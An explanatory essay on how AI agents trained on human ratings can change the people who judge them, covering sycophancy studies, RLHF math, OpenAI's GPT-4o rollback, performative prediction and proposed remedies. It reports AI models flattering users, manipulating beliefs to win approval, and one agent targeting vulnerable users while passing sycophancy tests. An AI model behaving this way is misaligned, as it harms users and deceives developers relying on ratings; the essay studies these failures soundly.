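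In the smallest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would currently rate a day of conspiracy theories at −100, but the first day turns him into a believer who rates each further day at +100. Suppose both versions of Bob rate a day without them at 0.

| Days of conspiracy theories | Each day rated by Bob as he is that day | All days rated by the original Bob | All days rated by the final Bob |
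|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

An AI that maximizes the ratings Bob gives at the time will leave him alone if it plans one day ahead. If it plans three or more days ahead, it will convert him, even though the original Bob would object to every one of those days.

We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable. If the AI were offering piano lessons, which Bob dreads until he has had one, many people would want the AI to go ahead.

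Much milder influence can change how people judge their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some used a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others used one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people who used the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

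So flattery changed people's view of the conflict and raised their rating of the model that flattered them. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts, and they chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. But the flattery was common. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

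In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and the flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where the transcript suggested that distortion had actually occurred, approval was above average if users had adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values. These latter users often expressed regret, for example about sending a message the AI had drafted. Users can rate an AI lower for harm they notice, but those who still hold a false belief don't know that it is false.

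Cases this serious are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. Users also choose which conversations to rate, so the ratings may not represent ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when an agent trains on ratings that its own advice can affect. In one setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The agent learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit this setup is unrealistic because it assumes everyone enjoys the harmful choice.

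In a more plausible test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the agent for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. The agent learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Testing in simulation can miss this behavior, because a small random sample of users may include none of the vulnerable ones.

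### Why a KL penalty misses flattery

Flattery, like copying an old pump reading, is common enough among people that a KL penalty barely discourages it. Suppose a base policy agrees with a user's false claim half the time, and agreement scores half a point more than correction. At β = 0.5, the agent agrees 73% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.11 nats per reply. The divergence is the same whether the agreement merely pleases the user or persuades them to stop taking their medicine, because the calculation doesn't include the effect on the user.

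The flattery in every reply would count toward a limit on total KL, but so would a harmless change of style. The penalty on situations, which worked for insulin dosing, is closer to what developers need here, but it would require measuring users' beliefs and wishes, which is much harder than measuring glucose.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when KL-penalized training makes a trait more common. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, the change in the probability of agreement is

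Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

with the covariance and the average taken over the base policy's own replies. Agreement rises whenever it goes with a higher value of exp(r/β), and it hardly changes if the base policy already almost always agrees or almost never does. In the example above, the formula gives the rise of 23 percentage points.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

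Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreement (half a point in the example) to hold it at the base policy's rate. They prove that this changes the trained policy less, measured by KL divergence, than any other way of preventing a rise. But it leaves the base policy's flattery in place, and it needs a program that reliably detects agreement with false claims. Agreement can be as subtle as a choice of which facts to mention, and an agent trained against a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. They have not tested whether their correction preserves the other benefits of training.

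Some of these effects appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

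OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update on April 28.

So users' approval misled OpenAI twice, as a reward in training and as evidence about whether to release the model. The company noticed the problem within days and could restore the earlier version, which supports Cannell's view that developers can correct a poor evaluator. But it couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a KL penalty, so the episode is evidence about what behavior users' ratings reward, but not much evidence about how well a penalty would have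 worked.

### When the data follow the agent

If developers retrain on new data after an agent has been in use for a year, some of that data comes from people the agent has influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. A model is at a stable point when it already fits the data its use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

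In one of their examples, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on what a model predicts. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and every 10 points added to the prediction add 2 points to the true chance. A model trained on data collected under the 50% prediction will predict 70%, but once it is in use the coin lands heads 74% of the time. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then to 74.8%, and eventually to a stable point at 75%, where the prediction matches the true chance.

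| Model | Predicted chance of heads | True chance once the model is in use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Model with the lowest error | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The model with the lowest error overstates how lopsided the coin is. Its prediction is further from the truth than the stable model's, but that prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Repeated retraining doesn't find this model because each round treats the current data as fixed. A training method that accounted for the model's effect on the coin would find it.

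Retraining doesn't always converge, and a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model, isn't always good. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the main condition for guaranteed convergence, which is that the data must respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point is the model with the highest error on the data it produces. This can happen even when retraining is certain to converge.

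Bob's case has two stable points. If the AI leaves him alone, an evaluator trained on his answers will recommend leaving him alone. Once he believes conspiracy theories, an evaluator trained on his equally honest answers will recommend more of them, which keeps him believing. Carroll and colleagues observe that regularly retraining the reward model may not free a person from such a state. This seriously limits Cannell's remedy, because retraining helps when an evaluator has fallen behind the agent, but not when the agent has changed the answers people give.

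The behavioral prior can shift too. If people pick up a habit from agents and go from doing it 1% of the time to half the time, training a new prior on their behavior reduces the KL divergence needed for an agent to always do it from 4.6 nats to 0.7.

Whether a system learns to exploit its effect on the data depends partly on how developers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) notes that a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable. Many systems don't learn to do the second because their training rewards only the immediate result. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round but raises it by one point in the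 next. Programs trained only on the current round's reward should therefore avoid cooperating, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

The researchers then trained many programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned only from the current round's reward. In this test, cooperating meant giving up reward now to improve the program's own future situation. In a simulated news service, the same selection process made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the simulation so that recommendations change users, so the finding is only that selection makes the change larger.

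A company runs a similar selection process when it tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one whose users seem happiest, judging by their ratings after a month. It will tend to keep versions that happen to change their users in ways that raise the ratings, even if no version plans that far ahead.

Generated pictures also affect later models, because people post them online and developers collect some of them as training data. Suppose a generator makes pictures 15% more saturated than the data it learned from. If each new training set contains 30% generated pictures and 70% photographs, the generator's pictures settle at about 23% more saturated than photographs. If developers trained only on generated pictures, saturation would double in five rounds. Taste may also shift if people who see polished images every day come to expect polish and rate less polished pictures lower.

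But this feedback is slow, because people have to publish the pictures, developers have to collect them, and a new model has to replace the old one. An agent can flatter a user and receive the rating in the same conversation. Image developers can also keep photographs that predate image generators. Agent developers can keep old ratings, but they can't stop the people who gave those ratings from changing.

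### Protecting the people who judge

One remedy is to reward an agent only for immediate results, so that it gains nothing from changing people in ways that would help it only later. This works for Bob if the AI plans only a day ahead. But the agent can still gain from influence that brings an immediate reward, and most of the bad behavior that Williams and colleagues found came from conversations of one or two turns. Short horizons can also hide later harms. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, and they note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. OpenAI's first statement about GPT-4o, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, attributed the model's sycophancy to the company having "focused too much on short-term feedback."

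Short horizons are also hard to enforce, as the selection experiment showed. Krueger and colleagues moved each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any benefit from its changes would go to another program. This brought cooperation in the game down to nearly its original level in most cases, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. Even when developers manage to keep an agent's horizon short, the agent can't do work that takes preparation, because it ignores the future.

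Another remedy is to have people judge a plan before the agent carries it out. The original Bob could then read "turn Bob into a believer" and refuse. The plan's effects can't change the judge before he decides, but an attractive description of the plan can, and writing one is itself an action. The judge also has to predict the consequences, which the critic in the 2022 discussion thought people couldn't do reliably. Cannell replied that imperfect planning is no more likely to lead to bad outcomes than good ones. That may be true of a plan picked at random, but picking plans by expected approval favors the ones that judges overrate. Approval in advance also prevents the agent from adjusting to what happens along the way, unless it stops and asks again.

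Judging by earlier preferences means keeping the reward function a person had at the start and ignoring later changes. This is what people want when they ask an assistant to refuse their future requests for fast food. It also removes the direct reward for making someone easier to please. But it can hold people to views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose client at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns after the client would have started to question them. Similarly, if Bob is already a believer when the developers record his preferences, the AI will try to keep him believing.

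An AI that serves a person's earlier preferences can even change that person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike a poet's life. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although he is now unhappy every day.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including several of these, and conclude that each one either risks unwanted influence or forbids too much. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a settled theory of whose wishes count when wishes change. The most cautious objective lets an AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to having no AI. In Bob's case, the AI could only do nothing, which seems right.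 But the same objective would also stop a tutor from teaching algebra to a pupil who hates it now but would later be glad to have learned it.
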